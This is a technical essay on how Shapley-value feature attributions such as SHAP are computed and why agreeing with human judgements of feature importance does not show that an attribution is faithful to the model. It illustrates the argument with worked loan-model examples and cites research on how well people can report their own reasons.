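# Agreement between Shapley-based feature attributions and human judgements of feature importance

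## What a feature attribution and a human importance judgement each claim

Feature attribution explains a machine-learning model's output by scoring how much each input feature contributed to it. A feature might be an applicant's income, a word in a text or a segment of an image. One prominent group of methods bases its scores on the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the proceeds of cooperation among the players of a game. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced the best known of these methods, SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations).

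A loan officer can list what counts against an applicant, and a doctor can name the test results that point to a diagnosis. Researchers collect such human importance judgements, compare them with the scores from a Shapley-based method, and often treat a close match as evidence for the method. How strongly a match supports the method depends on what the judgements and the scores each describe, and they usually describe different things.

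### A refused loan

A bank uses a model to screen loan applications. The model takes in a woman's income, existing debt, postcode and time in her current job, and rejects her application.

Suppose the model refused the woman because of her postcode, and would have approved her with the same finances at an address across town. That is a fact about the model, whether or not anyone at the bank knows it.

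The bank also runs an attribution method on the decision. The method feeds the model altered versions of the application, records how the output changes, and condenses the results into one score per feature. If existing debt gets the highest score, that ranking is a claim about the model, and in this case the claim is false.

The bank then asks an experienced loan officer which features matter here, and she also answers debt. Her answer is about lending and draws on years of watching people repay or fail to repay. She has never seen the inside of the model, and her answer doesn't depend on how it works.

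So the attribution and the officer agree, and the model did something else. Here are the possibilities when the officer's answer is debt and the model used either debt or postcode:

| What the model relied on | Top feature in the attribution | Top feature for the officer | Do the two lists agree? | Is the attribution right about the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | Debt | Debt | Yes | Yes |
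| Postcode | Debt | Debt | Yes | No |
| Postcode | Postcode | Debt | No | Yes |
| Debt | Postcode | Debt | No | No |

Unless it experiments on the model directly, the bank has only the attribution's list and the officer's. When the lists agree, it cannot tell a sound model with an accurate attribution from a model that used the postcode while the attribution pointed to debt. When they disagree, it cannot tell an accurate attribution of a bad model from an inaccurate attribution of a sound one. Any agreement score has the same limitation.

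The two lists can also differ without either being mistaken, because they may be answers to different questions. The scores in a Shapley attribution add up to the gap between this applicant's output and the model's average output. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, therefore read them as an answer to "why this output rather than the average one?" A loan officer who has to account for a refusal will more likely explain why this applicant was refused when some other applicant was approved. Kumar and colleagues draw on social-science research which found that people explain an event by contrasting it with another event that did not happen. They add that the average output may not belong to any possible case.

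An attribution score is also not advice on how to change a feature. Kumar and colleagues describe a model with a single feature whose output averages 0 and peaks at 2, when the feature equals 1. A person whose feature value is 1 gets an attribution of +2 and might take this as encouragement to increase the feature, but any increase would lower the output.

The officer's answer is also a limited account of how she decides, because people may lack direct introspective access to the processes that shaped their judgements. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) cites this finding from cognitive science as a warning against assuming that a convincing reason is the source of a decision.

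### Players, payouts and features

The Shapley value measures how much of a jointly earned payout each player deserves. It is the amount the payout grows when that player joins the group, averaged over every possible order in which the players could join one at a time. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, called the result a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

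In one of his examples, a landlord owns a cornfield and landless peasants do all the work. With a single peasant, neither the land nor the labour yields anything alone, so whoever arrives second adds the whole crop. Each arrives second in half of the orders, so they split the crop equally.

The Shapley value is one of several ways to divide credit, as another example shows. In a market where one trader owns a left glove and two others each own a right glove, a pair is worth one dollar and a single glove is worth nothing. The Shapley value gives about 67 cents to the owner of the left glove and about 17 cents to each owner of a right one. Under pure competition, the right gloves would fetch nothing because one of them is surplus. Both divisions are coherent. The Shapley value credits players for what they could have contributed in other line-ups, and a ranking based on it assumes that idea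 of credit.

To explain a model, researchers treat the features as the players and the model's output as the payout. A feature "joins" when its value becomes known. Researchers must still choose what the model should output when only some of the features are known. The scores depend on this choice, which the next section covers.

Hart's *Shapley Value* (2008) describes the value as a central solution concept for cooperative games, with applications in economics and politics. Kumar and colleagues recount that Kruskal in 1987 and Lipovetsky and Conklin in 2001 proposed dividing a linear regression's explanatory power among its predictors in the same way. These rankings were global, ordering features across a whole dataset rather than explaining any single prediction.

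*An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) applied the Shapley value to single predictions. Earlier general-purpose methods hid one feature at a time and checked whether the prediction changed. The paper shows how this fails with the expression "1 OR 1", which is true if at least one of its parts is true. Hiding either part alone leaves the result certain, so the one-at-a-time test gives both parts a score of zero, although together they determine the answer. Similarly, if a loan applicant had two past defaults and the model treated either one as enough for a refusal, both defaults would score zero.

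Štrumbelj and Kononenko solved this by considering every subset of features. When both parts of the expression are hidden, it has a three-quarters chance of being true. Learning the value of either part makes it certain to be true, and learning the other then adds nothing. The Shapley rule splits the one-quarter increase equally, giving each part one eighth. Because the number of subsets doubles with every added feature, they also provided a way to estimate the scores by sampling.

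Lundberg and Lee then observed that six existing explanation methods all produce a baseline number plus one contribution per feature. They proved that, among explanations of this form, only the Shapley values satisfy all three of the following conditions. The baseline and contributions must add up to the model's output, a missing feature must get zero, and a feature's score must not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination with other features. The theorem is a strong argument for dividing credit by Shapley values. But it takes as given what the model outputs when some features are absent, and it cannot show that the scores match anyone's sense of what drove a decision. Lundberg and Lee used user studies to test that match.

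### Faithfulness and plausibility

The standard terms here are "plausibility", which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and "faithfulness", which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020, *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*). In the loan case, if the model used the postcode, an attribution that names debt is plausible to the officer but unfaithful, while one that names the postcode is faithful but may well seem implausible to her.

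Jacovi and Goldberg think that confusing plausibility with faithfulness is dangerous. Their example is a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes reflects the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because the judge has no reason to doubt it. Their follow-up, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), defines an explanation as plausible if it is convincing, regardless of whether the model was correct or the explanation is faithful.

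Agreement with people measures plausibility directly. If the officer's own list starts with debt, an attribution that starts with debt will, almost by definition, look reasonable to her. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plausible to Actionable* that researchers generally score plausibility either by asking people to rate explanations or by comparing explanations with human ones. They discuss prose explanations generated by language models, but two of their cautions concern the human judgements themselves and so also apply to feature attributions. A layperson may accept an explanation full of technical terms that a doctor would recognise as flawed, and competent people often explain the same decision in different ways. A plausibility score therefore always depends on whose judgement is used.

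Agreement with human judgements does not by itself show that an attribution is faithful to the model. That inference also requires three things of the people judging. They must know the model well enough to tell which features moved the output. They must judge what influenced the model, even where they would have decided differently. They must also divide credit roughly as the attribution method does, since two people who know exactly how the model works could still divide it differently.

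An attribution that matches expert judgement may still misdescribe the model, because even an accurate model may not use the features that experts rely on. If postcodes happen to track repayment in the bank's records, a model can predict well from them while using few of the features the loan officer considers.

Lundberg and Lee stated that their test assumes good explanations should be consistent with those of "humans who understand that model". This was reasonable in their studies because the models were tiny. One computed a sickness score from two symptoms, and a few sentences could describe it completely. But most people whose judgements are used to evaluate attributions are like the officer, who knows the task but hasn't been shown the model.

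Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, since anyone who understood the model would not need the explanation. They list the SHAP paper among works that conflate faithfulness with plausibility. Their argument seems a little too strong for toy models. Nobody needs SHAP to explain a two-symptom score, but testing a method where the answer is known is a sensible check before using it elsewhere. Such a test can show that people find SHAP's rule for sharing credit natural, but not that the method still recovers what matters inside a model with hundreds of features, which no participant could fully understand.

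The alternative is to test faithfulness on the model itself, without human judgement. One common test erases the features that an explanation ranks highest and checks whether the output changes. If the bank blanks out the woman's debt and the refusal stands, that is evidence against an attribution that ranked her debt highest. But erasure can mislead when either of two features is enough to produce the output, as in the "1 OR 1" example. Jacovi and Goldberg say such tests assume that the parts of an input contribute independently, an assumption they do not necessarily endorse. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still treats validating faithfulness as an open problem, because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly and the available proxies rest on different assumptions. Because any explanation simplifies the model and so loses something,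 Jacovi and Goldberg recommend asking whether it is faithful enough for a given use, rather than seeking a yes-or-no verdict.

### Why anyone compares the two

Some researchers compare attributions with human judgements to validate an explanation method, as Lundberg and Lee did. They treat disagreement as evidence against the attribution, which is safe only if the model works the way the people making the judgements think it does.

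Developers and managers make the same comparison to validate a model, and they treat disagreement as evidence against it. This inference requires the attribution to be faithful. Kumar and colleagues retell a case from Passi and Jackson's fieldwork with a corporate data science team, in which managers declared a model "useful" based solely on its list of feature importances, because some highly weighted features matched their business intuitions. When other features looked odd, a data scientist reminded them that models do not approach data as humans do. Because disagreement did not count against the model here, the comparison could hardly have led the managers to reject it.

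A team cannot use one set of results to check both the attribution and the model. If the team trusts the attribution because it matches the experts' judgements, and then trusts the model for the same reason, it has checked neither.

The remaining purpose is oversight. An overseer reviews, approves or audits a model's decisions, and needs to know whether to let a particular one stand. If the attribution ranks the postcode first, she can object that an address should not decide a loan. Attributions could do the most good here, but only if they are faithful enough to show her reasons she objects to, which they could not do if they always matched her own list of important features.

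Attributions could help overseers make better decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that explains a model's answers by highlighting random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would do better at their task because sensible-looking highlights go with correct answers, so they would learn when to trust the model. The highlights would still have no connection to what the model relied on.

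## Computing a Shapley ranking

To compute a Shapley ranking, an analyst picks the number to explain, decides what the model should output when some features are absent, averages each feature's marginal contributions, and sorts the features by the absolute size of those averages. The theorem in Lundberg and Lee's 2017 paper fixes only the averaging. Analysts who make different choices in the other steps can get different rankings for the same model and input.

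### The number to explain

Many classifiers produce a raw score and then convert it into a probability between 0 and 1. The two rise and fall together, but explaining one instead of the other can change the Shapley ranking. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) gives an example in which the score is the sum of two features, and both have the same positive value in the case being explained. The features tie when the score is explained, but when the probability is explained, the feature that varies more across the population gets more credit. Learning its value leaves only the steadier feature uncertain, so the probability can move further from one half than it would if only the steadier feature's value were known.

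The features tie exactly on the score, so a slightly higher value for the steadier feature would rank it first on the score but still second on the probability. Anyone comparing a Shapley ranking with human judgements therefore needs to know which output the ranking explains.

### What "absent" means

A model that takes five inputs will not run on three, so the analyst needs a rule for filling in the other two. This rule is the value function, v(S), which defines the model's output when only the features in the set S are known.

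The simplest rule uses a fixed baseline, a single reference case that supplies every absent value. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) illustrates how much depends on this case with a linear model that takes a person's height, weight and gender, and a baseline of all zeros. A man's gender gets no credit if the data code men as 0, but gets -10 if they code women as 0, although both versions of the model make the same prediction for him. A baseline of average values removes the discrepancy, but its gender is half male and half female, which describes nobody in the data. With images, a pixel that matches the baseline can get no credit.

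The marginal rule draws the absent values from background data, such as a sample of the training set. If only income and debt are known, the analyst keeps the applicant's values for those two, copies the rest from one background row and runs the model, then repeats this for every row and averages the outputs. This gives the same scores as using each row in turn as a fixed baseline and averaging the results. Some combinations will be odd, because the copied values come from people with quite different incomes and debts.

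The conditional rule avoids odd combinations of feature values by averaging only over cases that match the known features. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP this way, but because conditional averages are hard to compute, they assumed that the features were independent and used the marginal rule as an approximation.

Exact matches are rare, so the average may cover only a handful of rows or just the person's own. Chen, Covert and colleagues give the example of a height of 5.879 feet, which hardly anyone shares. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) describe the extreme case in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*. If none of an applicant's values occurs elsewhere in the data, any one feature is enough to identify her row. The first feature in each order then gets credit for the whole difference between the model's output for her and its average output. Averaging over all orders gives every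 feature equal credit, whatever the model does. They report that adding a tiny amount of noise to a diabetes dataset makes all ten features' scores identical.

Analysts estimate the conditional averages by treating similar values as matches, assuming a normal distribution, or training a second model. Each method adds an error that is hard to measure, because nobody knows the true conditional averages outside artificial data.

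There are other options besides these three rules. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) compared eight Shapley variants, including one that draws absent values uniformly from a range and another that draws them from cases where the model gave a particular kind of output. They see little consensus on which variant to deploy. Rankings from an all-zeros baseline diverged from those of variants that sample real data, and fraud analysts found some variants clearer than others.

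### Averaging the marginal contributions

Once v is fixed, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ ( s! (n − s − 1)! / n! ) × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

Here n is the number of features, S is any set of features that leaves out i, and s is the number of features in S. The sum Σ runs over every such set, including the empty one. S ∪ {i} is S with i added, so the last bracket is the marginal contribution, the change in output from adding i to S.

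The fraction is the weight of that contribution. An exclamation mark denotes a factorial, the number of ways to order a group of items, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1 = 6. The weight is the share of all n! feature orders in which the features in S come first, then i, then the rest. With five features, the empty set has a weight of 1/5, and the four one-feature sets have a weight of 1/20 each, or 1/5 together. The sets of each larger size also total 1/5, so what a feature adds on its own counts as much as what it adds when all the others are already present.

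Only this formula satisfies all three of the conditions that Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy, missingness and consistency. Local accuracy means that the scores plus φ₀, the output with no features known, add up to the model's output. Missingness means that a missing feature gets a score of zero. Consistency means that a feature's score falls only if at least one of its marginal contributions falls.

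Consistency is easiest to understand by looking at a method that lacks it. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) compares two small decision trees for a patient who has a fever and a cough. Model A outputs 80 when both symptoms are present and 0 otherwise. Model B adds 10 to Model A's output when there is a cough, so the cough matters more in Model B. All four combinations of symptoms are equally common.

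An older technique, the Saabas method, follows the patient down the tree and credits the feature at each split with the resulting change in average output. Model A splits on fever first, which gives fever 20 and cough 40. Model B splits on cough first, which gives cough 25 and fever 40. Cough scores lower in Model B, even though that model relies on it more. The Shapley formula averages over both orders, which gives each symptom 30 in Model A, and cough 35 and fever 30 in Model B.

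These guarantees concern v, which depends on the analyst's rule for absent features as well as on the model. Every value function has its own Shapley values, each with the same three properties. Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that the variety of value functions makes the uniqueness result meaningless. That is harsh, since the theorem still rules out methods like Saabas. However, the theorem doesn't help analysts choose a value function. They propose a further requirement, Dummy, stated in terms of the model itself: a feature that never affects the model's output must get zero. Fixed-baseline and marginal scores meet this requirement, but conditional scores can violate it.

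### Two identical features

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, show the violation with a two-feature example. The features, x1 and x2, are always equal, and both are 0 half the time and 1 the other half. The model outputs x1 and ignores x2. The case to explain is (1,1), where the output is 1.

| Known features | Output under the marginal rule | Output under the conditional rule |
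|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x1 only | 1 | 1 |
| x2 only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The rules differ only when x2 alone is known. Under the marginal rule, x1 still comes from the background data and equals 1 in half of the cases, so the output averages 0.5. The conditional rule uses only cases with x2 = 1, and x1 is also 1 in all of them, so the output is 1.

The features can join in two orders. Under the marginal rule, x1 adds 0.5 in either order and x2 adds nothing, so the scores are 0.5 and 0. Under the conditional rule, whichever feature comes first adds 0.5 and the other adds nothing, so each scores 0.25. x2 therefore gets half the credit even though the model never reads it.

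Under the conditional rule, weaker correlation moves part of the credit from one feature to another. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) simulates a model that computes x1 + 2·x2 + 3·x3 for the case (1,1,1), with features that average 0. If the features are independent, both rules give scores of 1, 2 and 3. If x2 and x3 have a correlation of 0.8, the conditional scores work out to 1, 2.4 and 2.6, while the marginal scores stay the same.

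### True to the model or true to the data

Janzing and colleagues think the marginal rule is right in principle, so they consider Lundberg and Lee's approximation better than the definition it approximates. They argue that the real characteristics x1 and x2 represent may be related for many reasons, but the inputs cause the program's output, and someone can change one input without changing the others. Setting x2 to 0 doesn't change the output, so x2 deserves no credit. This reasoning doesn't require knowing how the characteristics influence one another outside the program.

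The drawback of the marginal rule is that it runs the model on inputs that may never occur. In the example, it averages over the input (1,0), although the two features are always equal. This does no harm when the model just outputs x1, but a complicated model may behave erratically on inputs unlike its training data, and the marginal scores would include that behaviour.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue that the choice between the marginal and conditional rules depends on the purpose. The marginal rule is better for explaining a particular model, such as one a bank uses to refuse loans, because the attributions should then be true to the model. The conditional rule is better for learning about the world through the model, where the attributions should be true to the data.

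They tested the loan case with a logistic regression trained on records from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value, then reset up to ten of them to their averages, one at a time from the top, and tracked the predicted log odds of default. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This follows almost directly from the arithmetic, because in a logistic regression a feature's marginal score for the log odds is exactly the change that resetting it to its average would undo. No other ranking could do better. The experiment illustrates what the marginal score means, but it is weak evidence that the score would do better on a more complicated model.

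For the other purpose they used gene-expression data from leukaemia patients. They picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random, simulated a drug response from those 40 plus noise, and fitted a lasso, a type of regression that tends to keep only a few features from each correlated group. Ranking genes by conditional scores recovered more of the true 40 than ranking by marginal scores, because a true gene that the lasso had dropped could still get credit through the genes correlated with it. Switching to an elastic net, a regression that spreads its weights over correlated features, made the marginal ranking reflect the correlations better too.

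Chen, Janizek and colleagues trained a linear model on survey data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years, without using body mass index. Conditional Shapley scores still gave body mass index noticeable importance, because it correlates with waist circumference and other features in the model. They suggest that auditors could use such scores to detect when a model depends indirectly on a sensitive characteristic that its developers had removed, although they admit that a plain correlation analysis could do this too. Sundararajan and Najmi see the same behaviour as a danger, because an auditor who requires that a feature play no role could look at its conditional score and wrongly conclude that the model used it.

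Suppose the woman who was refused a loan asks whether her postcode counted against her. The marginal score shows whether the model used the postcode. The conditional score shows whether knowing her postcode would have helped someone predict the refusal. It could be large even if the model never saw an address, because poorer applicants live in that area. The marginal rule fits her question better, as long as the model behaves sensibly on unusual inputs.

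Another option, from *Causal Shapley Values* (2020), is to imagine setting the known features to their values in the world and letting any features that depend on them change accordingly. If income influences debt, setting income would shift debt as well. This requires a causal diagram, and Chen, Covert and colleagues point out that the vast majority of applications lack one.

### A loan model with known answers

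A simple model makes these ideas concrete and avoids the dispute. Suppose a bank scores applicants on five features: income, debt, postcode (entered as a number, with higher values for areas where borrowers repay more often), repayment history and age. The features are independent and standardised, so each has a mean of 0 and the same spread, with one unit equal to one standard deviation. A higher score favours approval:

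score = 2.5 × income − 2 × debt + 1 × postcode + 4 × repayment history + 0.5 × age

An applicant has a low income (-1.6), high debt (1.5), a postcode well below average (-2) and a slightly better repayment history than most (0.25), and is younger than average (-1).

In a linear model, a feature adds the same amount regardless of which features were added before it. Adding the applicant's income moves the expected score from 0 to -4, and then adding her debt moves it to -7. Debt would also add -3 if it came first. A feature's Shapley value is therefore its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the mean, φᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − mean of xᵢ). Because the features are independent, the marginal and conditional rules give the same values, as does a fixed baseline of average values.

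| Feature | Weight | Applicant's value | Contribution | Rank for this applicant | Global rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 2.5 | -1.6 | -4 | 1 | 2 |
| Debt | -2 | 1.5 | -3 | 2 | 3 |
| Postcode | 1 | -2 | -2 | 3 | 4 |
| Repayment history | 4 | 0.25 | +1 | 4 | 1 |
| Age | 0.5 | -1 | -0.5 | 5 | 5 |

The contributions add up to -8.5, her score. The average score is 0, so local accuracy holds. (Lundberg and Lee's formula for linear models gives the constant term as the average output, which is correct only if every feature has a mean of 0, as here.)

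Repayment history has the largest weight and ranks first globally, but it ranks fourth for this applicant because hers is close to average. A loan officer may therefore be right that repayment history matters most in lending, even if fourth is the correct rank for this woman. Ranking by absolute size also ignores the sign. Repayment history is the only feature in her favour, so it would not appear on a list of reasons for a refusal.

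The background data can change the order too. Suppose the bank compares her with approved applicants instead of all applicants, and that approved applicants average 0.4 on income, -0.4 on debt, 1 on repayment history and 0 on the rest. Under the marginal rule, her income now contributes -5, her debt -3.8 and her repayment history -3. Her history now ranks third instead of fourth and hurts her instead of helping her, although the model and her application are the same. Her history is better than the average applicant's but worse than the average approved applicant's, so both scores are correct for their comparison groups.

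### KernelSHAP, TreeSHAP and their errors

The exact formula uses v for every set of features, which is 32 sets for the loan model and over a million for a model with 20 features. Computing v for each set may require running the model on many background rows. Software therefore estimates the scores or takes advantage of the model's structure.

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, works for any model because it only needs to run it. It works as follows:

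1. Draw a sample of feature sets.
2. For each set, keep the applicant's values for the features in the set, fill in the others from the background data and average the outputs.
3. Fit a weighted linear regression that predicts these averages from which features were in the set.
4. Take the regression's coefficients as the scores.

The weight on a set of size s is (n − 1) / (C × s × (n − s)), where C is the number of sets of that size. With five features, a set of one or four features gets a weight of 0.2, and a set of two or three gets about 0.07. Small sets show the effect of features almost alone, and large sets show the effect of removing one or two. The formula gives the empty and full sets infinite weight, which amounts to requiring that the scores add up exactly. Lundberg and Lee proved that, with these weights and every set included, the coefficients are the Shapley values.

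One of KernelSHAP's two sources of sampling error is that it usually covers only some of the feature sets. *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement* (2026) notes that this error falls to zero once the sample includes every set, and proposes never drawing the same set twice, which also makes the remaining error easier to estimate. The size of the error depends on the model. *Shapley Values* (2025) shows that if v is linear, as in the loan model, the estimate is exact once the sampled sets are varied enough to determine the coefficients.

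For other models, the error depends on how the software allocates its samples. Chen, Covert and colleagues compared methods on three datasets. A version of KernelSHAP that pairs each sampled set of features with its complement (the features left out) reached the true values fastest on the datasets with 10 and 79 features. On the dataset with 280 features, methods that gave more samples to features whose contributions varied more did better, probably because many of the other features barely mattered and needed few samples.

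The other source of error is the background sample, and this one affects the loan model too. If the bank draws 50 background rows at random, each feature's sample average will typically differ from the true mean by about 0.14. This error is multiplied by the feature's weight, so repayment history's score is typically off by about 0.57 and age's by about 0.07. The true scores are +1 and -0.5, so age would rank above repayment history in roughly one draw in five. With 200 rows, this would happen in about one draw in 25.

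*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports a similar pattern in an experiment with 435 pairs of features. KernelSHAP noise made the order of 11% of the pairs unstable with 50 background rows and 4% with 200. Across 20 neural networks that differed only through retraining, 87% of the pairs were unstable. This instability may reflect real differences in which features each network relies on rather than estimation error, so a precise ranking for one network may be a poor guide to the next one trained on the same data.

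TreeSHAP uses the structure of decision trees to avoid sampling feature sets. It also works on the large collections of trees common for tabular data. Lundberg and colleagues observed that a tree can send many feature sets down the same branch. Their algorithm therefore goes through the tree once, rather than once per set, and tracks what proportion of the sets of each size reaches each leaf. In the running time, the square of the tree's depth replaces a factor that doubles with each added feature. For a model with 30 features and trees of depth 6, this reduces the factor from about a billion to 36.

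TreeSHAP has two versions with different value functions. The "interventional" version computes exact marginal scores for a set of background data, so the scores still depend on which background rows are chosen. The "path-dependent" version needs no background data. When it reaches a split on an absent feature, it follows both branches and weights them by the number of training cases that went each way. If income is absent and 60% of the training cases at a split on income went to the low-income branch, that branch gets a weight of 0.6.

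Chen, Covert and colleagues classify the path-dependent version as a biased estimate of the conditional scores. It returns the same numbers on every run, so running it twice would not reveal the bias. Sundararajan and Najmi had found its assumption about the data unclear, and Lundberg told them by email that it assumes the distribution "generated by the tree".

### From single cases to a global ranking

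The standard SHAP software ranks features across a dataset by averaging the absolute value of each feature's score over all cases. In the loan model, if the features also share the same bell-shaped distribution, these averages are about 3.2 for repayment history, 2.0 for income, 1.6 for debt, 0.8 for postcode and 0.4 for age. This order follows the size of the weights and differs from the applicant's own ranking.

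The average cannot show whether a feature matters a little for everyone or a lot for a few people. In *Summarize with Caution*, Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021) trained a model on US census data to predict who earns at least $50,000 a year. Capital gain ranked third by average absolute score (0.73), but it was among the top three features for only 20% of people. Hours worked per week had a lower average (0.43) but was in the top three for 34%. Capital loss ranked eighth by average but, because of a few extreme cases, second by range (its highest score minus its lowest). All ten machine-learning developers interviewed for the paper said they used the averaged ranking in their work, and some knew that it could mislead.

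Developers also use the averaged ranking to decide which features to drop. Bhattacharjee (2025) proves in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* that a feature's score can be exactly zero for every case the data could contain, even though the model clearly depends on that feature.

In the example of the two identical features, suppose the model outputs 1 when x1 and x2 differ and 0 when they match. They always match in the data, so the output is always 0, and under the marginal rule both features score zero in every case. Yet the output would flip if either input ever changed without the other, and the scores don't reflect this.

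To fix this, Bhattacharjee shuffles each column of the data separately before computing the scores. Shuffling produces the missing combinations (0,1) and (1,0), and both features then get non-zero scores. He proves that after this step, a small average score justifies dropping a feature. The shuffled data may describe people who don't exist. This makes the scores suitable for deciding whether a model can do without a feature, but a poor guide to what mattered for the bank's actual applicants.

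## Asking people which features matter

Researchers also choose which question people answer, what form the answers take, and whether people see the attribution first. Any of these choices can change the ranking that people give.

### Forms of answer

| Method | What the person does | What researchers get |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing points | Splits 100 points among the features | Relative sizes, without direction |
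| Rating | Scores each feature on a scale, such as 1 to 9 | Sizes that can tie, without direction |
| Ranking | Puts the features in order | An order, without the gaps between features |
| Marking direction | Says whether each feature raised or lowered the output | Signs, with sizes only if the scale has steps |
| Highlighting | Marks words or parts of an image | A yes or no for each word or region |
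| Recording gaze | Looks at the material while a device tracks the eyes | How long the person looked at each part |

Asking people to divide points among features is the method most similar to Shapley scoring, because both divide a fixed total. If an analyst drops the signs and scales the total to 100, the loan applicant's contributions of -4, -3, -2, +1 and -0.5 become about 38, 29, 19, 10 and 5 points. Only a method that records direction would show that her repayment history counted in her favour.

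In *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions*, Cash and Oppenheimer (2024) asked people who had just made 14 choices among hypothetical homes to rate six attributes from 1 to 9 and also to divide 100% among them. Ratings don't force people to choose between features, so a participant could give all six attributes a 9 and leave them unranked.

When people highlight important words, every marked word gets the same credit, and some people mark a whole sentence where others mark two words of it. Eye tracking doesn't require people to report anything, but a reader may linger on a word because it is unfamiliar. Wang treats gaze as suitable evidence for claims about attention, and what people attend to can differ from what they judge important.

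These methods might not all produce the same order. The psychologist Amos Tversky pointed to a large body of evidence that people give systematically different answers when asked for their preferences in logically equivalent ways.

### What the question means

Suppose the bank asks the loan officer which features matter for the woman it refused. The officer could take this as a question about what will decide whether the woman repays, what the bank's model relied on, or what a lender ought to consider. She might honestly give three different rankings:

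| Rank | Whether the woman will repay | What the model relied on | What ought to count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Debt | Income | Repayment history |
| 2 | Income | Debt | Debt |
| 3 | Repayment history | Postcode | Income |
| 4 | Postcode | Repayment history | Postcode and age (neither should count) |
| 5 | Age | Age | |

She ranks debt first for repayment because she has watched many borrowers with debts like these default. She ranks postcode above age because she knows that defaults are common in the woman's area. To say what the model relied on, she needs the scoring formula and the average applicant, from which she can work out the same order as the Shapley values. She also believes that lenders should judge people on their record, not their address or date of birth.

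A loan officer can rank features by how much she thinks the model relied on them, how well they predict repayment, or how much they ought to count. Only the first ranking can test whether an attribution is accurate. The second helps judge whether the model uses sound evidence, and the third helps judge whether the bank should be using the model. If a survey asks officers only "which features matter?", some of their disagreement may come from answering different questions.

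Researchers can test claims about the model by running it. For claims about the true outcome, *Clinical Judgment Analysis* describes a method that fits weights to a doctor's judgements of many cases. If researchers can independently establish each patient's condition, they can compare the doctor's weights with the "correct" ones. Neither check can settle which features ought to count.

### Importance and influence

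"Important" is ambiguous even when everyone is talking about the model. Främling, Westberg and colleagues (2021), in *Comparison of Contextual Importance and Utility with LIME and Shapley Values*, argue that Shapley values measure influence, although people usually call it importance. (LIME is another attribution method.)

They define a feature's importance as how far it could move the output. To measure it, they vary the feature over its whole range while the others keep their actual values, and divide the resulting spread of outputs by the full spread the model can produce. Utility is how favourable the feature's actual value is, from 0 for the worst value in the range to 1 for the best. Influence combines the two:

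influence = 2 × importance × (utility − 0.5)

Here 0.5 is the neutral point, and the 2 puts the result on a scale from -1 to 1. Suppose each feature in the loan model can range from -2 to 2. The score can then range from -20 to 20, a spread of 40. Changing repayment history alone can move the score by 16, so its importance is 16/40 = 0.4.

| Feature | Importance | Utility | Influence | Shapley value |
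|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repayment history | 0.40 | 0.56 | +0.05 | +1 |
| Income | 0.25 | 0.10 | -0.20 | -4 |
| Debt | 0.20 | 0.13 | -0.15 | -3 |
| Postcode | 0.10 | 0 | -0.10 | -2 |
| Age | 0.05 | 0.25 | -0.025 | -0.5 |

In this model, influence equals the Shapley value divided by 20. When an officer ranks repayment history first and a Shapley method ranks it fourth, the officer is ranking by importance and the method by influence.

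Importance and influence can also rank inputs differently in nonlinear models. Främling and colleagues give an example with two inputs whose importances are 0.72 and 0.18. In the case they examine, the more important input has a value slightly worse than neutral, and the other has its best possible value. By the formula above, the inputs' influences are about -0.16 and +0.18, so the less important input narrowly ranks first by influence.

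The distinction seems right, but their way of measuring importance gives both parts of the "1 OR 1" example zero importance, as the one-at-a-time test did. Their argument also applies mainly to local rankings, since the loan model's global ranking matches the order of the importances. Researchers who want to test a local Shapley ranking should therefore ask how far this woman's repayment history moved her score from the average. They can compare answers about general importance with a global ranking.

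### How well people know their own reasons

Experts who say which features matter are often describing their own practice, and they may be wrong about it. Nisbett and Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements. In one of their studies, 52 passers-by judged the quality of four pairs of nylon stockings that were in fact identical. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied it when the interviewer suggested it.

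They also describe an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows that comes closer to rating feature importance. Women read a long application for a job as a counsellor. The researchers varied five details, including whether the applicant was attractive, whether she had excellent academic credentials, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers judged how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible the applicant was, then reported on a seven-point scale how far each detail had raised or lowered each judgement.

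For intelligence, the reported effects correlated .94 with the actual effects. For liking, sympathy and flexibility, the correlations were -.31, .14 and .11. Other participants, who had seen only a short summary of each detail, predicted the effects about as accurately as the readers reported them, and their predictions for intelligence correlated .98 with the actual effects. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups drew on shared beliefs about what affects such judgements, and that the beliefs about intelligence happened to be right.

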